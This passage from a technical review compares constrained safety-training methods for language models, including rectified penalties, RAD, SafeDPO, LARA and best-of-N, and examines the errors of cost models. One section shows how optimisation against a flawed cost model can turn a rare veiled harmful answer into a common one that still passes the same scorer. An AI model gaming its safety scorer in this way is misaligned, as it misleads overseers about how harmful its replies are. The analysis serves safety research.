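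Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the mean:

maximise mean reward − λ × max(0, mean cost − limit).

The weight λ stays fixed. In the earlier example of minimising cos x while limiting sin x, no fixed weight on sin x gave the right answer, but a rectified penalty works because it is zero when sin x is below the limit. If the limit is 0.5, any weight above about 1.73 is large enough.

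If rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the certificate guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the best feasible model has a non-negative mean reward. Without this assumption, λ must be at least 2R/ε. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose λ by trial. Their cost scores lie between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for harm, and one of their tests used λ = 30. If rewards lay between 0 and 10, the theorem would guarantee only that the mean cost is at most 0.83. In the test, every reply scored below the threshold, but many became much less helpful.

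The certificate also assumes that training finds the best solution, and it still allows low-scoring replies to offset high-scoring ones. Half the replies could score 1 and the other half 0, for a mean of exactly 0.5. Because scores stay between 0 and 1, a refusal that scores 0 can offset only one reply that scores 1, but it can offset five harmful replies that each score 0.6.

### Limiting the whole distribution of scores

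*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the new model's full distribution of harm scores with that of the model before safety training. RAD sorts both sets of scores from safest to most harmful and compares scores of equal rank. If the new model's score is no higher at any rank, the new model is safer in the strong sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

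Training enforces something weaker. The constraint is

average over ranks of w × max(0, old cost − new cost) ≥ κ,

where w is the weight on each rank and κ is the required improvement. It adds up the ranks at which the new model is safer and ignores those at which it is more harmful. The table applies the different constraints to the ten replies above, assuming that every reply from the old model scored zero.

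| Constraint | Value for the ten replies | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −13 | At most −10 | Yes |
| Mean of max(0, cost) | 5 | 0 | No |
| RAD, equal weights | 18 | At least 10 | Yes |
| RAD, all weight on the worst fifth | 10 | At least 10 | Yes |
| RAD, all weight on the worst tenth | 0 | At least 10 | No |

With equal weights, RAD is looser than the mean constraint. The improvement in the mean equals RAD's total minus the deteriorations that RAD ignores, so any model whose mean falls by κ also satisfies RAD. If the harmful reply scored +150 instead of +50, the mean would be −3, which violates the limit of −10, but RAD's value would still be 18.

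The paper's result on tail risk guarantees an improvement of κ in the chosen risk measure only if the new model is no worse at any of the weighted ranks. Chittepu and colleagues report that the deteriorations typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

The experiments with RAD used Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified as safe 93% of replies from Safe RLHF, 92% from RAD with equal weights and 97% from RAD with weight only on the most harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The version with weight only on the most harmful replies beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, but both rates varied by about seven points between runs. Another version, whose weights rise exponentially towards the most harmful replies, had a clearer advantage, with 28.0%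 wins and 19.9% losses. Emphasising the most harmful replies therefore seems to help, but the evidence for any particular choice of weights is weak.

### SafeDPO and limits applied at inference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. SafeDPO adds a safety label to each reply. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, the method reverses a pair if people preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, so that the safe reply is always treated as the preferred one. It also adds a margin when one reply is safe and the other is not. *BSO* describes this margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the constrained problem.

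SafeDPO has no harm score for the language model to exploit during training. But the method still depends on the safety labels and the replies in the data set, and reversing the pairs does not by itself limit how often the trained model causes harm.

LARA leaves the language model unchanged and applies the constraint when it generates a reply. In Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the target is a distribution in which

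probability of reply y ∝ original probability × exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

Here β controls how far the distribution may move from the original model. Raising λ never increases the mean cost, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the value that meets the limit. The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

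The mean cost meets the limit exactly for this target distribution with the correct λ. Best-of-N sampling only approximates the distribution, although its mean cost did meet the limit in experiments. Methods that apply the score word by word use λ as a heuristic. The theorem bounds the error in the estimate of λ, not the harmfulness of the replies. Its constants are also so large that, with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ up to 2 and β equal to 1, one term in the error bound stays above 0.1 unless the method samples about 670 billion replies to each prompt.

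On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separately trained reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA avoids retraining, but the user must generate and score several replies to every prompt.

Pandit and colleagues also use best-of-N sampling, penalizing each reply whose harm score exceeds the limit. If at least one of the N replies is within the limit and the penalty is large enough, the chosen reply's score exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to individual replies, but it bounds only their harm scores.

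### When training finds the cost model's mistakes

Under LARA's formula, optimisation can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose the original model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives a veiled but usable answer. The cost model correctly gives the refusal a score of −5 but wrongly gives the veiled answer −2. The rewards are 1 for the refusal and 4 for the answer. With λ at 0.5, the combined scores are 3.5 for the refusal and 5 for the answer.

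Optimisation raises the veiled answer's share from 0.1% to about 0.45% if β is 1, and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. The cost model was right on 99.9% of the original model's replies. After optimisation with β at 0.1, it is wrong on almost all replies, yet the mean cost it assigns is still below zero. The optimised model would therefore pass a held-out test that uses the same cost model.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar problem. Pandit and colleagues derive a bound in which the effect of errors in the reward and cost scores grows with N when the method always picks the highest-scoring reply. More candidates mean more chances to find one that the models score wrongly. Pandit and colleagues suggest choosing at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen. This limits the effect of the errors but lowers the expected score somewhat.

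Peng and colleagues provide some evidence from training by comparing the share of replies that the cost model rated safe with the share that GPT-4 rated safe. Safe RLHF and their own method trained against the cost model, while SACPO trained on preference pairs in separate stages for helpfulness and safety.

| Method, starting from Alpaca-7B | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Difference |
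|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 20 points |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 39 points |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 21 points |
| Rectified penalty | 96.1% | 72.0% | 24 points |

The difference nearly doubled with Safe RLHF, as expected if training exploited errors in the cost model. But it grew by only four points with the rectified penalty, although that method also trained against the cost model and reached a better score. On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF again had the largest difference, at 31 points, compared with 20 before safety training. The cost model and GPT-4 scored replies to different sets of prompts, so some of these differences may come from the prompts.

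The LARA experiments avoid that problem, because the cost model and GPT-4o-mini scored the same replies. As λ rose from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2, the cost model scored best-of-N replies as less harmful, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the rater, whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so they recommend relying on the learned models. However, GPT-4o-mini did rate replies from a word-by-word method as less harmful as λ rose, so it could detect some improvements. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the cost model overstated the improvement in best-of-N replies or GPT-4o-mini failed to detect it.

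Cost models can also flag safe replies as harmful. Pandit and colleagues had experts review Safe RLHF's replies to 1,000 prompts. The experts judged at least 714 replies safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94 replies in total, 86 of them correctly. It therefore flagged at least 628 safe replies, often apparently because they contained words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which Safe RLHF's cost model passed 91% of Safe RLHF's replies. The different prompts may explain only part of the discrepancy.

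Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem to the rankings, because when people compare two safe replies, the loss raises the harm score of the more harmful one. In their example, this pushes a safe reply's score above zero, into the harmful range, but the example assumes that comparisons greatly outnumber safety labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both replies. With equal weight on the comparison and the label, the less safe reply in the example scores −0.45, which is still on the safe side.

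The alternative cost model learns only from safety labels, on 2,500 examples. It agreed with the experts much more often, passing 786 of the same replies, of which 714 were safe. The other 9.2% were harmful, about the same as the 8.5% for Safe RLHF's cost model, so its main advantage was that it rejected fewer safe replies. People also compared the two language models on 1,172 prompts and rated the new one less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455.

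### Allowing for an uncertain score

One way to guard against errors is to train several scoring models and distrust replies on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules for reward models: use the average score, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. It instead proposes a model that predicts a full distribution of rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also accounts for uncertainty about the reward during training.

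With several cost models, the cautious choice is to use the highest score or the average plus a margin. If five models gave the veiled answer scores of −2, −3, −1, −2 and +6, the answer would pass on the average of −0.4 but fail on the highest score. Either method works only if at least one model scores the answer as harmful. Models trained on the same labels may all score it as safe, and then neither their disagreement nor a margin based on it would reveal the error.

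New human labels address this more directly. Dai and colleagues collected them in every round, so each new cost model could learn from replies that the previous one had encouraged. This may explain why harm fell so much by human judgement, even though the cost models were imperfect.

People, rather than the cost model, could also judge the replies in the final safety test. If they found no harmful replies among 59 independent replies to held-out prompts, the developer could be 95% confident that they would judge fewer than 5% of replies to such prompts harmful, by the same calculation as for the false-alarm cap. Their labels would still contain errors.
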